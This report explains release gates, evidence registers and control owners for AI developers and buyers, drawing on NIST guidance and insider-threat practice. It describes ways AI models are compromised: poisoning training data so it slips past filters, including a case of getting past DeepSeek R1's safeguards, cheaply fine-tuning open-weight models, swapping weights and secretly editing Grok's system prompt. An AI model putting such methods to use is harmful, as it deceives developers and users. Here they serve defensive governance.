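# Release gates, evidence registers and control owners for organisations that build or buy AI models

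## What are release gates, evidence registers and control owners, and why do AI models need them?

Before an organisation releases or buys an artificial intelligence (AI) model, someone has to decide whether to go ahead, what evidence to base that on, and who is responsible for each safeguard. A developer faces this decision when it releases a new model to the public, and often earlier, when its own staff start using it. A bank faces it before signing a contract for a product that contains a model. Release gates, evidence registers and control owners help organisations make the decision in an orderly way.

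A *release gate* is a point that a model may not pass until it meets stated conditions and a named person or body approves. A company may have one gate before staff use the model, another before the public does, and another before a large update. An *evidence register* is a maintained record that links each claim about a model to its evidence, the model version tested, the relevant control and that control's owner. A *control* is a technical or organisational safeguard that reduces a stated risk, such as a filter that blocks requests for malware or a rule that two people must approve any change to the model. The *control owner* is the named person who is accountable for making the control work and has the authority to do so.

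Approval has to come before release because a developer cannot always take a model back. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, explains that once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies. It adds that people with copies can remove the safeguards more easily and use the model without being monitored.

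### How the instruments depend on one another

Suppose a developer claims that its coding model refuses to write malware. Without an evidence register, the people at the release gate rely on memory, and a colleague may remember a good test result from a version two months older than the one about to ship. A register solves this only if someone keeps it up to date. If an engineer updates the malware filter and no one is responsible for rerunning the test, the entry will still describe the old filter. The control owner is the person with that responsibility. But an owner who finds the filter broken a week before launch can only complain unless the company has a release gate, a point in the process where the finding can halt the launch.

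Companies sometimes write down one of these instruments and leave out another. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the documents in which AI companies set out how they will manage the most serious risks. One company got 50% for its go/no-go protocol because its document had clear matrices for deployment decisions but did not include the full basis for a decision or who makes it. The same document got 0% on whether every key risk has a defined owner. (A risk owner answers for a risk as a whole, which may involve several controls and several control owners.) These scores measure what the company wrote down. It may have owners whom the document does not mention, but an outsider cannot tell.

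*SAGE* (2026), a research proposal for controlling high-impact generative AI, combines a release gate and an evidence register in one signed file. Software assembles a release record containing hashes of the model and its policies (short codes computed from the files, which change if the files do). The record also lists the tools the model may use, a bound on the risk in each domain and the threshold for that bound, accepted risks, open findings, test versions, the approvers' roles and an expiry date. Independent security and safety approvers sign it. Before the model goes online, an automatic check compares the files with the record and verifies the signatures and expiry date. The model stays offline if there is a blocking finding or if the risk bound in any domain exceeds its threshold. A material change to the model cancels the approval, and evaluation and signing start again. Ownership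 is the proposal's weak point, because the record lists approvers' roles rather than named people, and a role can be vacant.

In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend that more than one person authorise a deployment, that an independent check confirm the deployed model matches the approved one, and that logs show who approved it, what tests were run and how the model should behave. They acknowledge that many of their proposed security measures slow developers' work, and give this as one reason the industry has not adopted them.

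### Producers and acquirers

The organisations that need these instruments have different roles. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes *model producers*, which develop their own models, from *system producers*, which build software on a model, and *acquirers*, which buy a product or service that contains one. When one organisation produces a model, another hosts a system that runs it and others use that system, the guidance suggests that the acquirer agree with the producers which party will carry out each task and how each will attest that it has done so. Without such an agreement, each party may assume that another has done a task such as testing a filter.

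One organisation can be a model producer, a system producer and an acquirer at once. A company might train a model, sell a chatbot built on it and license a competitor's model for its own offices. Large developers also use weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from other developers. Researchers at Cisco give the example of the chip company NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which, according to public documentation, descend from base weights in Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A customer who uses one of those Nemotron models therefore also takes on the results of Alibaba's training choices, even if the model is released under NVIDIA's name.

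It makes sense to count an organisation that downloads a bare model file as an acquirer too, although the NIST definition covers only products and services. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in joint guidance that enterprises which run a downloaded model on their own machines may have to supply the safety and security controls that a provider would otherwise handle. If they train the model further on their own data, they become model producers and have to answer the questions a producer would about what they changed.

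### What a model consists of

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple, connected processing units. A *weight* is a number that sets the strength of one connection, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* describes weights as the "core intellectual property and operational logic" of the systems that use them. Someone who gains access to the weights may be able to copy the model or change what it does.

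An algorithm sets the model's weights, rather than a programmer. Developers collect *training data*, a huge number of examples from across the internet, and run them through the network. When the output is wrong, the algorithm adjusts the weights. This pre-training takes weeks or months and produces a base model. *Fine-tuning* is further training for a particular purpose, using chosen examples (such as radiological images) or rewards for the kind of output people prefer. It needs much less computing power than pre-training, but it also changes the weights, so a fine-tuned model is a new version and old test results may not hold for it.

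A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions, in ordinary language, that the system producer gives the model along with the user's messages. Newsday found that the instructions xAI published for its chatbot Grok in May 2025 included "You are extremely skeptical. You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." A producer can edit a system prompt without retraining the model or changing its weights, yet users may notice the difference at once. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that xAI changed the instructions in July 2025 so that Grok would assume viewpoints from the media were biased, and that users accused the chatbot of a renewed tilt to the political right.

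Users therefore receive more than a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. People at a gate need to approve the whole *release bundle*, the exact set of weights, system prompt, filters, tools and settings that will be released together. If they approve only the weights, someone can later change the product's behaviour without changing anything they reviewed.

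### Why nobody can review a model line by line

A reviewer can check ordinary software by reading its code. If a payment program must refuse transfers above a limit, that limit is written in the code, and the reviewer can see whether the figure is right. Whether an AI model refuses to write malware cannot be checked this way, because it depends on a vast number of weights acting together, and a reviewer who opened the file would see only numbers. Comparing the file before and after fine-tuning shows which numbers changed, but not which changes matter to whom.

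Some of the work can still be reviewed in the ordinary way. Booth and colleagues note that engineers can track versions of the source code that defines a model's architecture, much as they do for other software. But the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning, where tracking is limited. They advise applying secure practices as far as possible and documenting the parts and artifacts that those practices do not cover. An evidence register therefore needs an entry for what is unknown about them.

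Deliberate tampering is harder to spot for the same reason. Security tools can flag a malicious change to program code. But when an attacker adds poisoned examples to the training data, Banerjee and Aarne explain, the effect becomes part of the model's learned behaviour and leaves no obvious trace in the finished file. Researchers can examine the weights for signs of hidden behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne think this often catches what outside testing misses, but the work is demanding and far from complete.

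A release gate for a model needs more written evidence than one for ordinary code because approvers cannot settle a doubt by reading the model itself. They have to rely on records of where the data and weights came from and who handled them, tests of the exact version to be released, and people who can vouch for the safeguards around it.

### Integrity, and three routes to a bad release

Security specialists commonly sort threats by whether they harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Stealing a copy of a model's weights breaches confidentiality, while flooding a data centre with traffic until it stops working breaches availability. Banerjee and Aarne define *integrity* as an AI system's freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise its outputs or behaviour. Customers still receive the model that the developer approved after a theft, but after an integrity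 breach they receive a different one under the same name.

Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets the least attention of the three. Outages directly cost a company revenue, so it has a strong incentive to prevent them. RAND has published a threat model and a defensive framework for the theft of weights, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent for tampering. The word "or" in their definition matters because an executive with full authority to change a model could still do so secretly, and a rule that banned only unauthorised changes would not cover that.

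Outsiders can tamper with a model without access to the company that develops it. Developers gather much of their pre-training data from public sources, so an attacker can plant text where they are likely to collect it. Banerjee and Aarne cite a researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator", who put malicious text into public code repositories that became training data for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and who could then get past its safeguards. An attacker cannot control whether planted text survives the developer's filters. A surer method is to fine-tune a downloadable model and pass on the altered copy. Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer, did the fine-tuning step in about an hour for under $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*.

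An insider has better opportunities to poison a model, because fine-tuning data mostly comes from private sources and an employee with access can study the filters and write examples that pass them. An insider could also train a poisoned model separately and replace the legitimate weights with its weights. Tests of the original model would still be valid, but they would not cover the replacement.

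The best-known case of unauthorised change was a simple edit to a system prompt. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt on the social network X to make it give a specific response on a political topic, according to the xAI statement that VentureBeat reproduced. Grok's responses that week included conspiracy theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI already required a review of prompt changes but admitted that this one had circumvented it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised extra checks on what its employees could change, which suggests that an insider made the edit. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. xAI disowned the May edit, but it was technically the same kind of change as the July edit,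 which the company made itself. Someone comparing the two texts afterwards would need a record of approvals to tell which edit xAI had authorised.

AI models can also behave in ways that nobody intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fabricated information, flawed code and misleading advice among the failures of current systems, and finds that available techniques do not reduce them enough for many high-stakes settings. The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance warns that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks, so customers who make these changes may not notice the problem.

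A model with unintended faults can still have a matching hash and valid signatures, because it is the model the developer meant to ship. Nor does good behaviour in tests prove that a file is the right one. In the words of the guidance quoted by Help Net Security: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore want acquirers to establish where a model came from before they test it, and to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk. A register needs both test results and signatures to cover all three routes.

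### Alder and the bank

In this invented example, a developer called Alder is preparing to release Alder-2, a model that writes and edits computer code. Alder trained the weights itself and fine-tuned them, partly on examples from an outside contractor. It sells the model inside a coding assistant, with a system prompt, a filter against malicious requests and tools that can read and change a customer's files, so it is both model producer and system producer. A bank is considering the assistant for its programmers. The bank is an acquirer, and if it later fine-tunes Alder-2 on its own code, it will also be a model producer. The assistant could write weak password checks into the bank's software because Alder's training data contained poisoned code, because an Alder engineer swapped the weights the night before launch, or because training introduced an ordinary flaw that no one noticed. The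 bank's programmers would see the same weak code in each case. Alder has to decide whether to release Alder-2, and the bank has to decide, with much less information, whether to let the assistant work on its payment systems.

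## What does secure software development already offer?

NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* (SSDF) sorts established advice from security specialists into four groups of practices: preparing an organisation's people, processes and technology; protecting software from tampering; producing releases with as few security flaws as possible; and responding to flaws found later. It divides each practice into numbered tasks. A task describes a result, such as a protected archive of every release, and the organisation chooses how to achieve it. Buyers and suppliers can both use the numbering, so a bank can ask a supplier for evidence on a particular task instead of asking whether its security is good.

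NIST circulated a first draft of its secure development framework in June 2019 and released version 1.1 in February 2022. The framework's tasks span the whole of development because security generally takes less effort and money the earlier a team deals with it, as *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* explains (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025). The difference can be large for a model, because engineers can delete poisoned examples from a dataset before training but may have to retrain the model once it has learned from them.

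The NIST guidance that distinguishes model producers, system producers and acquirers adapts this framework. NIST published it in July 2024 as SP 800-218A and calls it a *profile*, meaning a version of the framework fitted to one use. Booth and colleagues keep most of the original tasks, add advice on applying them to AI models, and add new tasks, such as protecting model weights from unauthorised changes and checking training data for signs of poisoning. They rate 21 of the 48 tasks as high priority, 22 as medium and 5 as low. "High" means critically important compared with other tasks, and "low" means beneficial but generally no more important than most of the rest.

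The profile has no release gate, evidence register or control owner under those names, but some of its tasks supply parts of each.

| Instrument | Task | What the organisation does | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release gate | PO.4.1 | Defines criteria for security checks and tracks them during development | Medium |
| Release gate | PW.2.1 | Has a qualified person who did not work on the design review it, alongside automated checks | High |
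| Release gate | PW.8.2 | Tests the model, documents the results, and retests after retraining or when it adds data sources | High |
| Release gate | RV.2.2 | Plans its response to flaws, including when to stop using a model or roll back | High |
| Evidence register | PO.3.3 | Sets up its tools to produce records of security work | Medium |
| Evidence register | PO.4.2 | Gathers and protects the information it needs to apply its criteria | Low |
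| Evidence register | PS.2.1 | Gives acquirers hashes or signatures to check what they receive | Medium |
| Evidence register | PS.3.1 | Archives each release with its supporting data | Low |
| Evidence register | PS.3.2 | Keeps and shares the provenance of every component | Medium |
| Evidence register | PW.3.2 | Tracks where data came from and lists data of unknown origin | Medium |
| Ownership | PO.2.1 | Defines roles and responsibilities and reviews them periodically | High |

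### Tasks for a release gate

An organisation that carries out PO.4.1 writes down the conditions for a release gate before it has the results. This makes it harder for a team with a launch date to decide afterwards that whatever score the model got was good enough. Booth and colleagues add that an organisation should consider having a person review and approve security checks beyond a certain level of risk. This is the closest they come to a release gate, and in their scheme a consideration is weaker than a recommendation. They do not specify who the person should be or whether that person can stop a release.

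Under PW.2.1, an independent reviewer confirms that the design meets the security requirements and deals with the risks the organisation has identified. A design review covers less for a model than for ordinary software, because engineers can train the same design on two datasets and get models that behave differently. A reviewer can judge whether a malware filter is in the right place and whether a data supplier is a sensible choice, but finding out what the model learned requires testing it after training.

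Under PW.8.2, Booth and colleagues recommend retesting a model when its producer retrains it or adds new data sources. This covers the most obvious way for a test result to go out of date. It is too narrow for a release bundle, though, because it omits changes to prompts, filters and tools, such as xAI's edits to Grok's instructions. An organisation that approves bundles should treat a change to any part as a possible reason to retest.

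The decision to release a model can also turn out to be wrong. For this case, Booth and colleagues recommend in RV.2.2 that organisations set criteria for when to stop using a model and when to return to an earlier version. They also suggest being ready to stop using the model at any time and continue the work by other means. The people at the gate can ask to see these criteria before they approve a release. In the invented example, Alder might decide before launch to withdraw Alder-2 if it confirms a single case of the assistant writing a hidden way past a password check. That rule would be harder to agree on once thousands of customers depended on the product.

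Sometimes an organisation wants to go ahead with a model that fails a condition. The practice that covers software design (PW.1) allows this if the organisation justifies any security requirement it relaxes or waives. A justification is useful, but an exception also needs an approver and an expiry date. Without an expiry date, a waiver that a team wrote for one urgent release can easily become permanent.

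### Tasks for an evidence register

The profile uses the word *artifact* for "a piece of evidence". Under PO.3.3, an organisation sets up its development tools to produce artifacts as the work goes on, such as an attestation that a training dataset is intact and came from the stated source. An attestation is a signed statement that someone has carried out a step or met a requirement. A record that a tool makes at the time is usually more reliable than one an engineer writes later from memory.

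Other tasks help producers and acquirers verify a model and trace its origins. Under PS.2.1, a producer provides hashes or digital signatures for the model, its components and its documentation, so that an acquirer can check that nobody altered them in transit. PS.3.2 covers provenance, the recorded origin and history of each part. Booth and colleagues recommend tracking the provenance of the model, its derivatives, and the software libraries and pipelines used to build it. A producer can share some of this information in a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components. Booth and colleagues also recommend keeping track of models trained on sensitive data, such as payment card details or health records, and deciding whether to restrict access to those models to people who are already allowed to see the data.

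Producers cannot always find out where their data came from, so under PW.3.2 Booth and colleagues ask them to document which data has no known origin. Suppose, again in the invented example, that Alder's contractor cannot trace one batch of the code it supplied for fine-tuning. If Alder lists the batch as untraced in its register, the approvers can ask for extra tests or have Alder train without it. Otherwise, they will probably assume that all the data has a known source.

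Booth and colleagues rate none of the register tasks in the table as high. Two of them, PO.4.2 and PS.3.1, are among the five tasks in the profile that they rate as low. The other three concern software components built in-house and the settings of tools that turn source code into programs. Booth and colleagues do not explain individual ratings. A plausible reason is that the ratings reflect how much each task does for security during development, when keeping an archive does not stop attacks.

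A low priority for archiving may be reasonable for ordinary software, since a company that still has its source code can usually rebuild a lost release. But a model's source code does not contain its weights, so a developer that loses the weights has to train the model again, and is unlikely to reproduce it without a full record of the data and settings. Under PS.3.1, Booth and colleagues recommend documenting the entire training process and the reasons for choosing a model, so the low rating applies to some of the information that approvers most need.

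The ratings are also somewhat inconsistent. Planning a rollback is part of a high-priority task, but a company can only roll back to a version it has kept. If Alder had saved the weights of its previous model but not the matching filter and system prompt, it could not restore the product it had tested. Similarly, Booth and colleagues note that reviewing the training data after the fact can help identify the cause of a flaw, yet they list storing that data only as something to consider.

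The low rating does less harm for test results, because documenting them is already part of PW.8.2, which is rated high. But under that task a team uses its own workflow or issue tracker to record the problems it finds. Someone still has to collect the entries and match them to the criteria and the version up for release. An organisation that worked through the profile in order of priority could reach its release gate with thorough tests but no easy way to show which release they apply to. Booth and colleagues intend the priorities as a starting point and expect organisations to set their own. An organisation that relies on a release gate should move both tasks to high.

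### Who does each task

Ownership gets a better rating, with PO.2.1 marked high. Booth and colleagues recommend that the roles an organisation defines cover model development, model operations and data science as well as ordinary programming. Related tasks cover training people for their roles and getting senior managers to commit to secure development. However, defining a role may not give a control a specific owner. An organisation could complete PO.2.1 by making "the data science team" responsible for the malware filter, and nobody on the team would know that rerunning the test was their job. The task also does not include giving anyone the authority to hold up a release.

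Dividing the work between companies is harder. In June 2024, while the profile was still a draft, *IBM to NIST* (Livesay, 2024) reported that IBM had asked for "a clear delineation of the roles and responsibilities for developers and deployers", which IBM thought would make the recommendations easier to put into practice.

The final text came out a month later and left IBM's request largely unmet. Booth and colleagues leave the division of tasks to agreements between the companies. The main table lists each task with its priority and advice, but has no column showing whether the model producer, the system producer or the acquirer should carry it out.

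One recommendation is to log and analyse all of a model's inputs and outputs. If Alder runs the coding assistant on its own servers, Alder could keep the logs. But the logs would contain the bank's source code, so the bank might prefer to keep them itself. It would then need staff who could recognise an attack in them. Either arrangement could work, but the contract has to specify which.

There is a case for leaving the division of tasks open, because the same model may run on the producer's servers, a cloud company's servers or the customer's own machines, and a single fixed division would be wrong for some of these. A default division for each common arrangement would have avoided that problem and given smaller buyers something to cite in negotiations.

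### What the profile leaves out

Booth and colleagues set three limits on the profile that matter for a release decision. It covers only cybersecurity, so organisations have to manage privacy, intellectual property, bias and other risks separately. It covers model development, including building models into other software, but not deploying or operating the resulting systems. Organisations may also adapt or omit items according to risk, cost and feasibility, because the profile is "not a checklist".

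Because the profile is restricted to cybersecurity, it covers some of the three routes to a bad release more fully than others. Several high-priority tasks deal with poisoned data and tampering with weights, but an accidental flaw falls within the profile only if it creates a security problem. The profile applies if Alder-2 writes weak password checks, because they are a vulnerability. Code that calculates interest wrongly is outside the profile's main concern, even though it may lose the bank just as much money.

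The profile's omission of deployment is also awkward, because a release gate sits between development and deployment. A few of its tasks do extend into deployment, including those on rollback criteria and on monitoring inputs and outputs. But the profile does not cover which customers should get a model first, or how many should have it before the producer looks at the results.

Organisations can choose which SSDF tasks to adopt, so a supplier's claim to follow the framework does not mean much by itself. Two companies could both make it honestly after adopting different tasks. A buyer needs to ask which tasks the supplier carries out, which it left out and why. Following the tasks also does not guarantee fewer vulnerabilities. NIST writes that the practices "should help" producers reduce them, which is a reasonable expectation, but the profile contains no measurements of how much they help.

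NIST released a draft of version 1.2 of the underlying framework on 17 December 2025, in response to an executive order that called for updated guidance on developing and delivering software securely and reliably. The draft adds a practice on continuous improvement and another, PS.4, on robust and reliable updates. NIST says PS.4 is meant to get producers to test updates and deliver them responsibly, preferably with customers controlling when they take effect. NIST planned to publish the final version by 31 March 2026, but its overview page, updated on 13 April, still listed version 1.1 as final.

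PS.4 applies to software in general, but customers of AI companies particularly need it. When a producer runs a model on its own servers, it can replace the model overnight and keep the same product name. A bank that had tested the old version would then be using one it had never tested. To give customers control, the producer would have to let them stay on a named version until they had tested the new one.

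### Authorization to operate

The SSDF covers criteria, tests and records, but it does not assign anyone the release decision. US federal agencies have long had a senior official make this decision for their own computer systems. Before a system goes into use, the official decides whether to grant it an *authorization to operate*, based on a security plan, an assessment of whether the controls work, and a list of open weaknesses with plans for fixing them. Signing the authorization means accepting the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after the agency applies its controls. If the official finds that risk too high, the system does not go into use.

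This is the closest of the older patterns to a release gate for a model. The official can decide without inspecting the system, and approvers of a model have to do the same because they cannot read its weights. The list of weaknesses is especially useful because systems are expected to have some, and the official has to decide what to do about them. If a listed weakness later causes harm, there is a record of who knew about it and accepted the risk.

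A security plan resembles an evidence register with control owners. Mondaq's *Rethinking Risk Assessments For Tech Transactions And Mergers And Acquisitions* describes such a plan as covering the assets an organisation protects, the controls in place, the people responsible for them and the connections between systems. These plans are hard to keep current. NIST published its earlier guide to them in 2006, and organisations often drafted a plan once and seldom updated it. Technology buyers also routinely accept audit reports, security test summaries and questionnaires that may be months or years old by the time a deal closes.

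NIST revised the guide on 30 June 2026. It now also covers privacy and supply-chain plans, and encourages organisations to keep the information in machine-readable form so that software can collect much of it automatically and officials can see a nearly up-to-date picture of a system. AI developers need this even more, since they may change a prompt or a filter several times between formal reviews. Software can report that a filter has changed, but someone still has to judge whether the old test results apply to the new one.

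Private companies have used similar gates. Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, its process for building secure software, includes a *final security review* shortly before release. A security adviser examines the product team's work and the problems still open. The product can pass, or pass with exceptions that the team records and corrects later. If the adviser and the team cannot agree, the team has to fix the problems or take the dispute to executives. The adviser therefore has influence but no final veto, and an executive who overrules the adviser has to do so openly.

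### Supplier self-attestation in the United States

An agency can examine its own systems closely but has far less access to its software suppliers. For several years the US government tried to address this through *self-attestation*, in which a supplier signs a statement that it follows certain practices. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) traces the policy to an executive order that President Biden issued in May 2021.

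The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, turned the order into a requirement. Agencies had to get a signed form from the producer before using certain outside software, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued the form, which listed practices from the SSDF. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) dates the government-wide process to 2024.

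The Biden administration had also called for the government to write the form into its procurement rules, but the Trump administration retracted that directive. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) reports that many in the industry took this as a sign that the new administration disliked the form. On 23 January 2026, OMB's director, Russell Vought, withdrew the requirement altogether.

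In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called the process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also said it kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and ignored the threat from insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and set assurance policies that match their risks. They may keep using the form, and they may use their contracts to require a software bill of materials. Vought makes each agency head ultimately responsible for the security of whatever the agency allows on its network.

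Steve Lipner, who runs SAFECode, an industry body for software security, disagreed in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, writing that SAFECode had not found the attestation especially burdensome. He wrote that its main concern was that the form covered only a subset of the SSDF. He thought any organisation with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the framework's requirements and produce artifacts as part of its normal work.

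Neither man gives figures, so it is hard to say how much the form cost suppliers or whether it made their software safer. They may also have different companies in mind. A supplier that already keeps good records can sign with little extra effort. A supplier without them must either build a security programme or sign a statement it cannot support, and signing is much cheaper. Vought is right that a signature can replace security work, but withdrawing the form does not give agencies better evidence. Agencies must now decide for themselves what to ask for, and Morrison Foerster expects this ad hoc approach to create more uncertainty for government suppliers.

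The invented bank would face the same weakness if it relied on a form from Alder. It would have Alder's word that the company follows certain practices, but no test results for Alder-2 and no hash to compare with the file that Alder approved. An attestation can go into an evidence register, but the entry should link to the records behind it or state that the bank has not seen any.

Suppliers and customers who want to go beyond signatures can use an updated guide to assessing software security, which the Center for Internet Security (CIS) and SAFECode released in July 2026 (CIS and SAFECode, 2026). The guide is based on the SSDF and links security practices to roles within an organisation and to artifacts that can serve as evidence of those practices. A customer can use it to ask a supplier for a particular record and to identify which role should be able to produce it.

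## What does insider-threat practice add?

A release gate built from secure-development tasks still depends on the people who run it. The engineer who tests a model could falsify the results, and the colleague who publishes it could substitute a different file. Insider-threat specialists start by assuming that a person who can legitimately pass the gate may be the attacker, or may be helping one unknowingly.

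*Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) defines an insider threat as the potential for someone who "has or had" authorised access to an organisation's critical assets to use that access in a way that harms the organisation, on purpose or by accident. The guide comes from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, whose CERT repository holds more than 3,000 insider cases that ended in a conviction or a finding of liability. These cases give its advice a better factual basis than most security guidance has. But the repository leaves out undetected insiders and incidents that employers settled quietly, so it probably under-represents the most careful attackers.

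### Malicious, negligent and compromised insiders

A malicious insider intends to cause harm, like an engineer who plants poisoned examples in a fine-tuning dataset. A negligent insider is careless, and might copy a model's weights to an unprotected laptop to finish work at home. A compromised insider is someone whose account an attacker has taken over, or whom an attacker is pressuring.

Official definitions concentrate on the first two. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* covers harm that insiders do "wittingly or unwittingly", through malicious, complacent or unintentional acts. In comments that Alger (2026) collected, Aviv Nahum, who runs the company Above Security, also listed people who are compromised or coerced.

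Banerjee and Aarne open their report with an imagined attack through compromised insiders. In it, Chinese intelligence operatives use targeted phishing to steal several pre-training engineers' credentials at an AI company. They use that access to work out how the company filters its training data, then flood public code repositories with poisoned examples that pass the filters. The engineers are loyal, but the company's logs would show their accounts being used to study the filters.

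The distinction affects which defences work. The threat of dismissal may deter a malicious employee but not a thief with a stolen password. Teaching staff to recognise phishing helps honest people but does little to stop a saboteur. Requiring a second person to approve risky changes helps in all these cases, as long as that person checks the change carefully and the attacker does not control both accounts.

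In the invented example, suppose an edit made at night from an Alder engineer's account weakens Alder-2's malware filter. The edit looks the same whether the engineer is hostile, made a mistake or lost control of the account. Alder should reverse it before investigating the reason.

### Access and approval

Gardner and colleagues link their advice to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. Organisations that already use the catalogue can find least privilege under AC-6, separation of duties under AC-5, and controls on system changes under CM-3 and CM-5.

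*Least privilege* means giving people access only to what they need for their jobs. Organisations often break this rule when someone changes jobs, because they add the new access without removing the old. A researcher who moves from fine-tuning to evaluation might keep the right to edit training data, and could then both tamper with a model and test it. Gardner and colleagues recommend reviewing access whenever someone changes roles and at least once a year. A developer that releases models every few months should also review access before each release gate.

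*Separation of duties* divides a task so that no one person can complete and conceal a harmful action. In ordinary software, a developer, a reviewer and a tester might each check a change independently. The equivalent rule for a model is that whoever trains it may not choose its tests, approve it and publish it alone. A trainer who had planted a hidden behaviour could choose tests that never trigger it. A trainer who could also publish the model could submit a clean version for testing and release a different one.

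*Dual authorization*, which Gardner and colleagues call the two-person rule, is narrower. It requires two people to approve the same action before it takes effect, as when two bank officials sign a large cashier's cheque. A few developer actions deserve this treatment, including signing the final weights, changing a live system prompt and switching off a filter. Gardner and colleagues warn that staff can easily get around separation of duties if only a policy enforces it. The same is true of dual authorization, so the software that publishes a model should require both approvals.

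In the invented example, suppose Alder splits the release of Alder-2 among four people. The training lead produces the weights. An evaluation lead chooses the tests and hides some of them from the training team, so nobody can train the model to pass them. An approver reviews the results, and both the approver and the evaluation lead sign the hash of the tested bundle. A release engineer publishes the bundle with software that rejects any bundle without both signatures. If someone swaps the weights the night before launch, the hash changes and the software rejects the bundle.

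This arrangement has two gaps. If the contractor's data contained poisoned code, all four people could do their jobs honestly and still release a bad model. The administrator of the publishing software could switch off the signature check, so Alder also needs two people to approve changes to the gate's software.

### Logs and backups

Some insiders in the CERT repository altered change logs to hide what they had done or to make a colleague look guilty. A developer should therefore send its logs to a separate system that the engineers whose work is logged cannot edit. Test results need the same protection, because if the person who ran a test can change the score after approval, the accuracy of the evidence register depends on that person.

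Insiders also sabotaged backups to make their attacks worse. Gardner and colleagues recommend that one person make backups and another restore them, and that the organisation test the process by restoring data from a random past date without warning. An administrator who knows the date in advance could make the backups work just for the test. An AI developer could pick an earlier release bundle at random, have someone restore it without warning, and compare its hash with the register. This would also show whether the rollback plan works.

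### Leavers and warning signs

Leaving a job is the most common source of stress in the repository. Gardner and colleagues count termination in 375 incidents and resignation in 245. The next most common, a change of position within the organisation, appears in 55. CISA's *Managing Risk of Adverse/Involuntary Employee Separation* (2024) covers telling the employee, managing access to buildings and computer systems, and staying vigilant afterwards. For a model developer, closing a leaver's accounts also means replacing any signing keys and automated-job passwords the person knew.

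Closing a leaver's accounts does not undo earlier sabotage. In one of the guide's cases, a programmer at a financial institution planted a *logic bomb* (code that does damage when a condition is met) soon after his employer put him on a performance improvement plan. The company dismissed him without knowing about the code, which then deleted or modified 50,000 financial records. Backups let the company restore the records and showed who had written the code. A developer should therefore review a leaver's recent changes to training code, datasets and scheduled jobs, particularly after a dismissal.

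Sabotage of a model may be harder to find in such a review. Gardner and colleagues describe an investment bank employee who altered a program that helped traders judge the risk of bonds. Her code raised the risk of their deals in tiny steps so that they would not notice. Another programmer found the changes while working on the program. Someone who poisoned a model to write slightly weaker security code could aim for the same gradual harm, and no colleague would find the sabotage by reading the weights.

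Colleagues may still notice the person's behaviour. They need a confidential way to report it that does not go through their manager, who may be the one they suspect. Someone also has to connect their reports with technical evidence. In January 2026, CISA recommended that organisations set up a multi-disciplinary team to oversee insider threats, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Publishes Insider Threat Management Resource*. Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guidance Targets Insider Threat Risks* lists security, legal, human resources (HR) and operations among the expertise the team should draw on. Such a team can combine facts that mean little separately. For example, HR may know that an engineer is about to lose his job, while security knows that he has just downloaded a training dataset.

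CISA revised its main guide to insider threats on 9 September 2026, as Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) lists new material on AI, remote work, visitor screening and involuntary departures.

### ByteDance's intern

In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern two months earlier. Its statement, which Futurism quotes in English, accused the intern of having "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team. Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* reports that the company denied any effect on its commercial projects, online business or large language models. Social media posts had claimed that the sabotage disrupted more than 8,000 chips used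 to train models and cost tens of millions of dollars, claims that ByteDance called exaggerated.

The statement did not explain how the intern did it. Wu (2024), in *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training*, relays a claim by the Chinese news outlet Jiemian that the intern exploited a vulnerability in Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to inject destructive code into ByteDance's shared models. Training became unstable, and the company's machine-learning team could not find the cause. The interference affected another team in the same department, according to heise online's *Rumors "greatly exaggerated"*.

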